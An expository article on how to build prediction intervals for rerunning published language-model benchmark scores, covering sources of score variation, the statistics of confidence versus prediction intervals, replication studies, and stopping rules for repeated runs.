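# Prediction intervals for reproducing a published AI evaluation result

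## What it means to rerun an evaluation, and why the score changes

Developers of language models and outside organisations publish the models' scores on sets of questions or tasks. Anyone who repeats such a test will rarely get exactly the published score, because it is based on a limited number of attempts and the model does not answer the same way each time. A prediction interval is a range built to contain the score of a future rerun with a stated frequency, usually 95%. It shows how much the score could plausibly differ by chance alone, so a new score inside it is no evidence against the published one. A score outside it suggests another cause, such as a change in the model or procedure, although one rerun in twenty will fall outside a correct 95% interval by chance.

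*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines most of the terms used here. A task, or in simpler tests a question, is a single item with a defined input and a criterion for success, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader scores each trial, and may be code that compares the answer with a key, a second language model applying written criteria, or a person. A run is one pass through all q questions of a benchmark, and its score is the share of questions the model gets right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions that evaluators usually run 8 to 32 times before averaging the scores. Each question is worth about half a percentage point in a run, so if a model happens to get six borderline questions right in one run and wrong in the next, its score falls by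 about three points even though the model hasn't changed.

### Four meanings of "reproducing" a result

The narrowest check is to regrade the saved outputs without querying the model again. This tests the grader and the bookkeeping. If the grader is ordinary code, the new score should match the old one exactly, so no prediction interval is needed. If the grader is a model, the interval covers only the variation in its grading.

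A same-question rerun asks the same model the same questions again and collects new trials. It estimates the model's average score on that particular list of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the score on each question into the model's average over infinitely many attempts at that question and a random remainder that averages zero. Only the remainder changes in a same-question rerun.

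When the rerun uses new questions of the same kind, both parts change. The quantity is now the model's average over the pool that both sets of questions came from, which Miller treats as hypothetical and infinite. Suppose the model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the pool. The variance of a single graded answer (the average squared distance from the mean) is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of question and 1/6 from the randomness of the attempt. The 1/12 disappears when the questions stay the same. Messing (2026) reports in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the American standards institute NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark from accuracy in general.

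Finally, someone may apply the same procedure to a later version of the model. This compares two models, even if they share a name. The scores then differ because of a shift in the true average as well as chance, so an interval that allows only for chance will be too narrow.

Anyone who reports a prediction interval must say whether it is for a rerun on the same problems or on new ones. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) computed the interval that people get by pooling all trials as though they were independent, using one code-writing benchmark at one temperature. The interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems.

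### Why two identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each position it assigns every candidate token i a number yᵢ, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. The software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. If two candidates have the numbers 2 and 1, the one with the larger number has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5, and its probability approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different choice early in a long piece of reasoning can lead to a different answer.

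Because a low temperature makes a model's output less random, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend a temperature of zero with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random generator), unless creativity or the default settings are themselves of interest. On their questions about compass directions, this reduced the spread of scores for most models, but it also changed the scores themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 0.55 to 0.59 on the larger of their two benchmarks. Miller advises against the practice partly because of such shifts. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions, so its average score is 2/3. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, which is right for three questions in four, so the score becomes 3/4. Either position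 is defensible when designing a new test, but a reproduction has to use the original temperature because changing it changes the quantity being measured.

Several recent models don't let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, documents the removal of the sampling parameters from Claude Opus 4.7, and developers in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* report an error when they try to set the temperature.

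Setting the temperature to zero, where that option exists, does not make a commercial service repeatable. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software changes the order of addition to suit the batch's size. That size depends on how many other people are using the service, which the tester can't see or control. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores from one call to the next, and when the top two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen.

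Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open Qwen3 model at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 runs. At the next token, the responses diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 continuing "New York City". When the lab substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

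An older explanation, which Blackwell and colleagues list among their reasons, is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab accepts the part about rounding, but points out that a graphics processor can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and return the identical result each time, and that the calculations a model uses to produce text do not normally depend on which processor finishes first. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also traces the variation to batching. Two earlier observations fit this account. Blackwell and colleagues got fully repeatable answers, with a fixed seed, from the one model they ran on a local machine. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, also got fully repeatable answers when they ran a small Llama model on their own processors without the usual speed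 optimisations.

The effect on scores can be considerable. Atil and colleagues ran five hosted models ten times each on eight tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and on some tasks the best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15%. Those models date from 2024 or earlier and the tasks had only 100 to 282 questions, so these figures don't show how large the effect is in current systems. Rounding also matters above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that it hardly changes token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly shifts those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the random draw is already least predictable.

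Testers who run an open model themselves can make its results repeatable by accepting slower runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for serving software that removes the batch effect. The same software accepts a seed with each request, so even draws at higher temperatures can be reproduced exactly. Because such a replay duplicates the old trials, it confirms that the software works as described but doesn't show how much the score would vary with fresh draws.

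Graders that are themselves models add variation for the same reasons. Messing separated the sources of variance in a safety benchmark, AILuminate, using 141 responses and three models as judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Repeated calls with everything else held constant accounted for less than 0.5%, partly because the score averaged over so many of them. On this evidence, variation between calls to the same judge should matter little in a rerun, but switching judges changes the procedure.

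Scores for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, also depend on the environment the agents work in. An early mistake alters the files or records that every later step depends on, so mistakes can propagate and compound, according to Anthropic's guide. Some benchmarks use a second model to play the customer whom the agent serves, and that model's behavior varies too. Technical faults can also change the score. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same open models, it encountered refused requests, empty or truncated replies, and calls that ran past a ten-minute limit. For that comparison, it scored errors that persisted after retries as wrong answers. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties, so a rerun on all 500 would be a slightly different test.

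### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose a tester runs a benchmark of 100 questions five times and gets scores of 71, 74, 69, 73 and 73. The mean is 72. The distances from it are −1, 2, −3, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 16. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives a variance of 4, and the square root of that is the standard deviation of whole-run scores, s = 2 points. (The division is by 4 rather than 5 because the scores lie a little closer to their own mean than to the model's true average.)

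The standard deviation, s, describes how much single runs vary. The standard error describes how far the mean of the five runs is likely to be from the true average. It equals s/√n, which here is 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. With more runs, the standard error shrinks towards zero, while s approaches the model's true run-to-run standard deviation. Confusing the two leads to false alarms. For example, a new run that scores 69 is more than three standard errors below the mean of 72, but one of the original five runs also scored 69. A prediction interval has to allow for both the scatter of the new run and the uncertainty of the old mean.

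Papers on evaluation also use "standard error" for a figure computed across questions from a single run. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/q), where p is the score as a proportion and q is the number of questions. A score of 72% on 100 questions yields 4.5 points, more than twice the s of the example. This figure is larger because it includes variation from the choice of benchmark questions, whereas the five runs all used the same questions.

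Atil and colleagues did not report standard deviations because the scores in their repeated runs did not follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. They prefer to report the highest and lowest scores. The gap between them, however, tends to grow with the number of runs, so it is a poor way to compare a paper with five runs to one with thirty. Publishing every run's score would let readers calculate either measure.

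### What a published result must state

Blackwell and colleagues ask authors to document the benchmark's size, the model and its version, the means of access, the parameters, the number of repeats, the date and the method for quantifying uncertainty. For computing a prediction interval the necessary items are these:

- the number of questions and the number of trials at each, with any questions left out;
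- the number of runs, and whether the published figure is one run's score or an average;
- the spread of the runs, as a standard deviation or as the full list of scores;
- the model snapshot, meaning the fixed version that a provider offers under its own name;
- the date of the runs;
- the settings, including the prompt, the temperature where one exists, the level of reasoning effort, the grader, the provider and, for agents, the surrounding software.

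A model's name often doesn't identify a specific snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier since the Claude 4.6 generation refers to one fixed set of weights, but some earlier models have a short alias that points to the newest dated snapshot. Blackwell and colleagues found that some services can be set to update the model automatically. Even with a fixed snapshot, the date of the evaluation matters because the provider can change the software around the weights.

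A setting is easiest to leave unreported when the tester never chose it. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that a request that omits the effort level runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 but at medium on Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI examined four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found that, for models reached over the internet, one defaults to a temperature of 0, two to 0.5 and one to 1.

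The spread, s, is the one item that a reader cannot work out later if a paper reports only a single run. A reader who wants an interval for the same questions can then only use √(p(1 − p)/q) as an upper limit on s, assuming that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. In the example above, that limit is 4.5 points, while the measured spread is 2 points.

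## Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A reader can use the mean and standard deviation of an evaluation's runs to calculate two ranges that look alike on a chart: a 95% confidence interval for the model's true average score, and a 95% prediction interval for the mean score of a later rerun. If the original evaluation were repeated many times, about 95% of the confidence intervals would contain the true average. If the original and the rerun were repeated together many times, about 95% of the prediction intervals would contain the mean score of the matching rerun.

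Both percentages describe how the method performs over many uses, and a particular interval can do better or worse. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, describe one original study followed by 1,000 replications and write that the original's interval would contain 95% of them, which is true only on average across original studies. When the rerun is as large as the original, a prediction interval from an original that lands exactly on the true average will contain more than 99% of reruns. If the original lands two standard errors away, it will contain about 78%. Spence and Stanley's simulation avoids this problem by drawing a new original for every replication.

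### Deriving the prediction interval

Let μ be the model's true average score and σ the true standard deviation of single-run scores around it, which s estimates. The original mean and the rerun's mean each equal μ plus their own error. Subtracting one mean from the other removes μ and leaves only the difference between the two errors, so predicting the gap between the results doesn't require knowing the true score.

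The errors do not cancel, because the variance of the difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024), in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, show this with two columns of numbers. The first column (9, 2, 6, 12, 4) has a variance of 12.64 and the second (3, 4, 5, 6, 7) has a variance of 2. The row-by-row differences (6, −2, 1, 6, −3) have a variance of 14.64.

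The mean of n original runs has a variance of σ²/n, and the mean of m new runs has a variance of σ²/m. The variance of the gap between them is therefore

σ²/n + σ²/m = σ²(1/n + 1/m)

and the two intervals are

95% confidence interval: original mean ± 1.96 σ √(1/n)

95% prediction interval: original mean ± 1.96 σ √(1/n + 1/m)

In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. (A larger multiplier replaces 1.96 when σ is itself an estimate from a few runs.)

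The prediction interval is √(1 + n/m) times as wide as the confidence interval, or about 1.41 times as wide when the original and the rerun have equal numbers of runs. As m grows, this ratio falls towards 1 and the two intervals converge, because the mean of the rerun approaches the true average. If a very large original is followed by a single new run, the confidence interval shrinks towards zero width, but the half-width of the prediction interval never falls below 1.96σ.

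The five runs from the earlier example had a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 2 points. If σ really is 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 70.2 to 73.8. The prediction interval depends on the size of the rerun:

| Runs in the rerun (m) | 95% prediction interval | How often a 95% confidence interval from five runs contains the rerun's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7 to 76.3 | 58% |
| 5 | 69.5 to 74.5 | 83% |
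| 20 | 70.0 to 74.0 | 92% |
| 100 | 70.2 to 73.8 | 94% |
| no limit | 70.2 to 73.8 | 95% |

The new score of 69 from the same example is well inside the prediction interval for one run.

Earlier uses of prediction intervals in replication mostly assumed that both studies had the same sample size. Spence and Stanley's version allows for different sample sizes and uses the original study's standard deviation for both, since the replication hasn't been run yet. Researchers can therefore publish the interval before collecting new data, which prevents them from adjusting the criterion after seeing the result. Spence and Stanley's 2024 tutorial, *Tempered Expectations*, teaches the calculation by hand and with free software. It argues that two common alternatives, comparing significance levels and judging confidence intervals by eye, are poor ways to compare two studies.

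### Why a 95% confidence interval misses one rerun in six

Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, calls it the "confidence level misconception" to believe that a 95% confidence interval will contain 95% of future results. For a rerun of equal size, the correct figure is 83.4%, which he and two colleagues had published in 2004. The limits of the confidence interval lie 1.96 standard errors from the original mean, but the difference between the original and rerun means has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. The limits are therefore only 1.96/√2 = 1.386 of these standard deviations away. A normally distributed quantity stays within 1.386 standard deviations of its centre 83.4% of the time, so about one rerun in six will fall outside the interval even though nothing has changed.

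Cumming and his colleagues also showed a mean and its confidence interval to researchers who had published in leading journals in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine, and asked them to mark where ten replication means might plausibly fall. The answers suggested that most of these researchers held the misconception. They expected about 5% of replication means to fall outside the interval, less than a third of the true figure.

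The 83.4% is an average, and individual intervals vary widely. The median confidence interval contains 89.6% of replication means, but a few intervals lie far from the true average and contain less than half. Bars of one standard error on either side of the mean contain 52% on average, so a reader who treats "72 ± 0.9" as the range for the next result will be wrong almost half the time.

Unequal sample sizes can make the error larger. Spence and Stanley simulated 50,000 pairs of studies for each of many combinations of sample sizes. With 500 participants in the original and 25 in the replication, the original's 95% confidence interval contained only 32.9% of replication means. With the sizes reversed, it contained 94.6%. The prediction interval contained between 94.7% and 95.3% in every combination. Language model evaluations often resemble the first case, because a developer may average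 many runs while an outsider may afford only one. If the developer averages 32 runs, then by the formula above, the developer's confidence interval will contain the outsider's score about 27% of the time.

### The psychology replications

The best-known use of prediction intervals to judge published results comes from psychology. In 2015, a team of 270 authors reported its attempt to replicate 100 studies, and the press concluded that only 36% had replicated. That figure is the share of statistically significant original findings that were significant again. A result is significant if one that large would rarely occur without a real effect. Lakens explains in *Replication Studies* that 97 of the original findings were significant and about 89 should have been significant again if the effects were as large as reported, but only 35 were.

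Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, objected to this way of counting because chance alone can move a result from just inside the threshold for significance to just outside it. They simulated 100 perfect replications of 73 of the studies, and the share of significant results ranged from 66% to 89%. Even 66% is far above 36%, so chance explains only part of the shortfall.

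They asked instead whether each new result fell inside a 95% prediction interval around the old one. They could do this for 92 studies, after converting the effects to a scale on which the variance depends only on the number of participants. *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016), the published version, reports that 77% of the replications fell inside. The preprint also gives 77%, but its counts put 70 studies (76%) inside the interval and two above it. It includes those two in the 77% on the grounds that an effect stronger than predicted has also replicated.

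That leaves 20 studies below the interval, when about two would be expected by chance. The preprint acknowledges that some effects may not replicate, or that the studies may have differed in ways the interval does not cover. The published abstract nevertheless describes the project's results as "statistically consistent" with what one might expect of a large replication effort. That description is too generous, because about ten times as many replications fell below the interval as expected by chance.

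The 77% also needs care because, according to the same abstract, imprecise original results produce wide prediction intervals, and almost any replication will fall inside a wide enough interval. In an example from Spence and Stanley, an original study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.30 and a replication with 1,000 people finds 0.04. The replication result falls inside the prediction interval, which runs from 0.02 to 0.54. Spence and Stanley advise against calling this a success, because the larger study is probably closer to the truth and suggests that the relationship is weak. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* used the same criterion for 97 effects and found that 56 met it. It makes the more general point that a less certain original finding is harder for a replication to contradict.

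Researchers disagree about how much variation to tolerate between a study and its replication. Stanley and Spence (2014), in *Expectations for Replications*, simulated thousands of ideal replications with the same participants, varying only the random measurement error. The results still varied substantially, and they argued that most people expect too much agreement between studies. *Realistic Expectations for Replications*, a 2025 reply to their work, calls their initial approach "far too pessimistic". The reply accepts the prediction intervals that Spence and Stanley later promoted, and uses them to argue that the earlier claims need revising. It concludes that even one failed replication deserves to be taken seriously if the study was well designed and large enough. It also argues that if researchers expect too little agreement, critics will find it prohibitively difficult to produce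 evidence against a published result. Similarly, an evaluator who doubles σ "to be safe" reduces false alarms but also hides real changes in the model.

### What a rerun inside or outside the interval shows

The expectation that 95% of reruns will fall inside the interval depends on five premises:

- the model has the same true average in both evaluations;
- the rerun follows the original procedure, including the prompt, the settings and the grader;
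- σ is correct for this kind of rerun, whether on the same questions or on new ones;
- the errors in the two results are independent;
- the original is an ordinary result, which nobody chose to publish because it was high.

If a rerun falls outside the prediction interval, either the one-in-twenty chance has occurred or at least one premise is false, and the interval alone isn't enough to tell which. The model or the procedure may have changed, or the interval may be too narrow. Estimating σ from runs that shared a random seed, for example, can make it too narrow, because those runs vary less than fresh runs would. A critic would have to rule out these more ordinary explanations before accusing a developer of misreporting.

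The one-in-twenty chance also accumulates across benchmarks. If someone reruns 20 unrelated benchmarks and every premise holds, the probability that at least one score falls outside its interval is 64%. One such score is therefore not unusual, even if it is the only one the tester reports.

If a rerun falls inside the prediction interval, chance alone could explain the gap, but the two true averages may still differ. Lakens points out that checking a prediction interval is the same as testing whether two results differ, and that this test often misses real differences when the original study is small. In the five-run example, if the model's true average has dropped by 2 points since the original evaluation, a single new run will fall outside the prediction interval only 15% of the time, and the mean of five new runs 35% of the time. Even with unlimited new runs, their mean would fall outside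 only 61% of the time, because the original mean is still uncertain. At that point, a fresh evaluation may be more useful than another comparison.

Agreement also doesn't show that the original score was right. Contini and colleagues note that the interval covers only sampling error, not mistakes in measurement. If the answer key marks five correct answers as wrong, the original and rerun scores will both be too low by about the same amount, and they will agree. Lakens describes how physicists at the Large Hadron Collider repeat experiments on a different detector as well as the same one, because more data from the same instrument would contain the same systematic errors. A different grader or a separately written test program would serve that purpose for an AI evaluation.

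Selective publication is harder to detect. Suppose a developer runs a benchmark five times and publishes only the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16σ above the true average, or 2.3 points when σ is 2. A reader who assumes the published score came from a single run will calculate a prediction interval of ±5.5 points for another single run. An outsider's rerun will then fall below the interval about 9% of the time instead of the usual 2.5%, so it will usually appear to confirm the inflated score.

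The direction of the gap is more informative when there are many reruns to compare. When the published score is the best of five runs, an outsider's run beats it only by being the best of all six, so the outsider's score will be lower five times in six. If outsiders reran 20 published results, and higher and lower scores were equally likely, the probability that 17 or more would come out lower is about 1 in 800. The psychology replications had a similar pattern, with 20 results below their intervals and two above. Lakens explains that selection and publication bias inflate published effects, because striking results are more likely to be published.

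The prediction interval formula does not correct for any of this. More elaborate methods exist for combining several studies, but according to *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), most cannot account for both publication bias and known differences between the studies at once. Publishing every run would remove the need for a correction.

### Developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond

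Epoch AI has compared developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question set described earlier, with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model that it had tested itself. The models date from 2023 to 2025. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) | Gap (points) |
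|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI treated its own score as the true average and tested whether the published score was more than 1.96 of its standard errors from that average. None of the eight published scores was that far away, and the largest gaps were exactly one standard error. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

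This test in effect puts a confidence interval around Epoch AI's score, because it leaves out the noise in the developer's figure. A prediction interval with the same standard errors would be wider, so all eight scores would fall inside it too.

The standard errors are probably too large for this purpose. For Claude Opus 4.1, Miller's single-run formula gives 3.1 points, close to Epoch AI's 3.2, so the standard errors probably include variation from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same ones. The closeness of the scores also suggests that the standard errors are too large. All eight gaps are within one standard error, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the standard errors were right and the developers' figures had no noise.

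With such wide limits, the comparison can rule out gross exaggeration but not a modest advantage. Any published score for GPT-5 between 80.2% and 88.8% would have passed. Six of the seven figures reported by developers were higher than Epoch AI's. If higher and lower were equally likely, six or more would be higher by chance about one time in sixteen. The average gap for the seven was 1.1 points. Luck, a better prompt, or choosing the best of several runs could each produce a gap of that size, and standard errors of two to three points are too large to separate these explanations.

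## How the width depends on the number of runs

The intervals above treated the true run-to-run standard deviation, σ, as known. A reader usually has only s, an estimate from a handful of runs. The formula that Blackwell and colleagues use for a 95% prediction interval allows for the error in s as well as the error in the mean:

mean ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/m)

Here t is the critical value of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, because the standard deviation is estimated from the scores rather than known. The degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information about the spread. There are n − 1 because the differences between the n scores and their mean always add up to zero, so the last difference follows from the others.

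In the five-run example, the mean was 72 and s was 2 points. With σ known to be 2, the interval for a rerun of five runs was 69.5 to 74.5. With σ estimated from the five runs, t is 2.78 and the interval widens to 68.5 to 75.5. For a single new run, the interval widens from 67.7–76.3 to 65.9–78.1.

The paper describes s as the standard deviation of the mean, which could mislead readers because it sounds like the standard error, s/√n. In the accompanying code, s is the standard deviation of whole-run scores. Putting the standard error into the formula would mean dividing by √n twice, and with five runs the interval would be less than half its proper width.

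Blackwell and colleagues set m equal to n because they want to know whether a repeat of the whole experiment would give the same average. The table gives the half-width in multiples of s for m = n and for a single new run.

| Runs in the original (n) | t | Half-width for a rerun of the same size (m = n) | Half-width for a single new run (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 12.7 s | 15.6 s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 3.51 s | 4.97 s |
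| 4 | 3.18 | 2.25 s | 3.56 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.76 s | 3.04 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.01 s | 2.37 s |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.66 s | 2.14 s |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.53 s | 2.08 s |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.28 s | 1.99 s |
| no limit | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 s |

### Why the first few runs matter most

The half-width for a rerun of equal size falls by a factor of 24 as the number of runs in each evaluation rises from two to thirty. Averaging contributes a factor of 3.9 (the square root of 15), because both evaluations' means vary less. The other factor of 6.2 comes from a smaller t, because s is better estimated. Nearly all of the drop in t comes early. A third run cuts t to about a third of its value, while going from ten runs to thirty cuts it by only a tenth.

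The multiplier for two runs is so large because two scores can land close together by luck. If the scores follow a normal distribution, s is less than half of σ 38% of the time with two runs, but only about 1% of the time with ten. Intervals calculated with 1.96 instead would contain the rerun's mean 70% of the time with two runs, 81% with three, 88% with five and 92% with ten.

For a single new run, adding original runs soon makes little difference. The half-width is 2.37 s with ten original runs and 2.08 s with thirty, and it can't fall below 1.96 s. A reader checking a published result can't change the number of original runs, n, but can narrow the interval by increasing the number of new runs, m. If the original had five runs, the half-width is 3.04 s for one new run, 1.76 s for five and 1.39 s for twenty, and it can't fall below 1.24 s however many new runs are added.

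With only one original run, the formula can't be used, because there are zero degrees of freedom and s is undefined. From a single attempt at each task, we can't tell whether the model would always produce that outcome or would produce it half the time. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves that if an interval based on one completed attempt per task is to have the right coverage for every possible set of tasks, it must sometimes stay wide even when repeated attempts would all agree and the single run is exactly right.

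Evaluators often repeat only the small benchmarks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, used ten runs of the 30-question AIME25 and one run of MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions. This is a sensible use of money, but it leaves the spread on the larger benchmark unmeasured. A reader can instead use the upper limit for s given earlier, √(p(1 − p)/q), which is at most 0.46 points for 12,000 questions. If chance variation is independent across questions, a single rerun should fall within about 1.3 points of the original score.

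### An experiment with up to thirty repeats

Blackwell and colleagues tested how quickly the interval narrows. They used six models that were current in 2024 but have since been superseded, and two benchmarks about compass directions. The smaller has 100 simple questions, such as which way a person watching the sunset is facing. The larger has 5,760 questions generated from templates. They ran each model up to 30 times, first at its default settings and then at temperature zero with a fixed seed (except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't accept a seed). They recorded the number of runs at which the full width of the prediction interval first fell below 0.01, or plus or minus half a percentage point.

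| Model | 100 questions, default settings | 100 questions, temperature zero | 5,760 questions, default settings | 5,760 questions, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not within 30 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3 7B | not within 30 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

They concluded that more than three repeats are rarely necessary at temperature zero with a fixed seed. This holds for 11 of the 12 combinations in the table.

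The larger benchmark usually needed fewer repeats, as expected. If luck on different questions is independent, s shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so 57.6 times as many questions should make s about 7.6 times smaller. Fewer repeats can still take more trials, since two runs of the large benchmark take 11,520 trials and thirty runs of the small one take 3,000.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

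Blackwell and colleagues recommend applying this procedure after each new run and stopping once the interval's width falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.01. This saves money because it adds extra runs only where scores vary. On a small benchmark, though, the rule often stops too early because the scores so far happen to be close together.

With two runs, s is the gap between the scores divided by √2, so the half-width is about nine times the gap. For the half-width to be less than half a point, the scores must differ by less than 0.056 points. Scores on 100 questions move in whole points, so this happens only when the two scores are equal, which makes both s and the interval's width zero. If the runs differ by one question, the interval is about ±9 points.

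With three to six runs, a set of scores passes only if all the scores are identical. With seven, a set can also pass if one score differs from the rest by a single question. An evaluation whose first two runs differ therefore cannot stop before the seventh run. The results in the table fit this pattern, as every 100-question evaluation that met the threshold did so at two runs or at ten or more.

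On 5,760 questions, two runs pass if their totals differ by three questions or fewer. Blackwell and colleagues report half-widths of 0.000, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.005 for evaluations that stopped at two runs on this benchmark, which correspond to gaps of zero, one, two and three questions. An interval of ±0.002 here reflects a difference of one question between two runs, so it is less precise than it looks.

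Suppose a model's true run-to-run standard deviation (σ) on the small benchmark is one question and its scores are roughly normal. Two runs will then tie about 28% of the time. If σ were known, the correct half-width for a rerun of two runs would be 1.96 points, and reaching half a point would take 31 runs. When the rule stops at a tie, its zero-width interval contains the mean of two fresh runs only about 20% of the time. The rule's overall coverage therefore could not exceed about 77%, even if every interval from the longer evaluations were correct.

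At temperature zero, GPT-3.5 Turbo met the threshold on the small benchmark after two runs, with a score of 0.87 ± 0.000. In a separate test comparing two providers of the same model, Blackwell and colleagues ran the same questions 90 times on each service, also at temperature zero and with the same seed, and got means of 0.833 and 0.840. The test statistic they report implies a run-to-run standard deviation of roughly 2 points. At default settings, the standard deviation was about 1.7 points, judging by the published half-width after 30 runs. Steadier scores therefore probably don't explain the apparent drop in the number of runs needed, from more than 30 at default settings to two at temperature zero.

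Chance may not be the whole explanation, because with a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of two runs would rarely fall nearly 4 points above the long-run average by chance alone. Runs made close together may resemble each other more than runs made at different times, or the service may have changed between the two tests. A user of the rule would have no warning of any of these causes.

Two runs can also tie because the model's answers are fully repeatable, as they were for Llama 3 7B, the local model. The total scores cannot distinguish this case from a coincidence, but the individual answers can help. If some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, the answers are not fully repeatable and the totals matched by chance.

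### Why the rule lowers coverage

For a fixed number of runs, some intervals are too narrow because s underestimates the true spread, and others are too wide because s overestimates it. The multiplier t is just large enough to give 95% coverage overall. The stopping rule upsets this balance because it accepts narrow intervals immediately and requires more runs when the interval is wide. The evaluations that stop early are therefore disproportionately those in which s is too low.

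*Relative fixed-width stopping rules for Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations* (2013) explains that a rule based on absolute width can end a simulation much too early if the estimated spread is unreliable in small samples. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) studies experiments that stop when the estimated variance is small enough. It proves that coverage returns to its intended level as the target width approaches zero, because a very strict target requires a large sample. This result gives little assurance about coverage when someone stops after two or three runs.

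Deciding when to stop adding runs based on their standard deviation does less harm than deciding based on their mean score. If scores are normally distributed, the mean of a set of runs is independent of its standard deviation, so stopping when the standard deviation is small makes the interval too narrow but doesn't bias the mean. A developer who stops when the mean looks good inflates the reported result.

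### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is a minimum number of runs. If the standard deviation is one question, five runs will all give the same score about 1% of the time, and ten runs will do so less than 0.01% of the time. A minimum of ten therefore removes the worst failures, though it doesn't make the coverage exact. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, also recommends choosing the size of the first sample carefully, and cites work on how much to enlarge it to avoid stopping too early. As the review notes, the width depends on the unknown standard deviation, so no number of runs chosen in advance can guarantee a particular width.

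An evaluator can also estimate the spread, s, from earlier runs of similar evaluations. The degrees of freedom then come from those runs, so a large collection of them brings t close to 1.96 even if the new evaluation has only one or two runs. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) apply a related approach to variation from prompt wording. They test a reference model on 100 combinations of wording and format, find how many are needed to estimate its average within one point with 90% probability, and use that number for the other models. In their tests, the number found with the small Llama 3.1 8B was a safe upper bound for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so a cheaper model may be able to serve as the reference.

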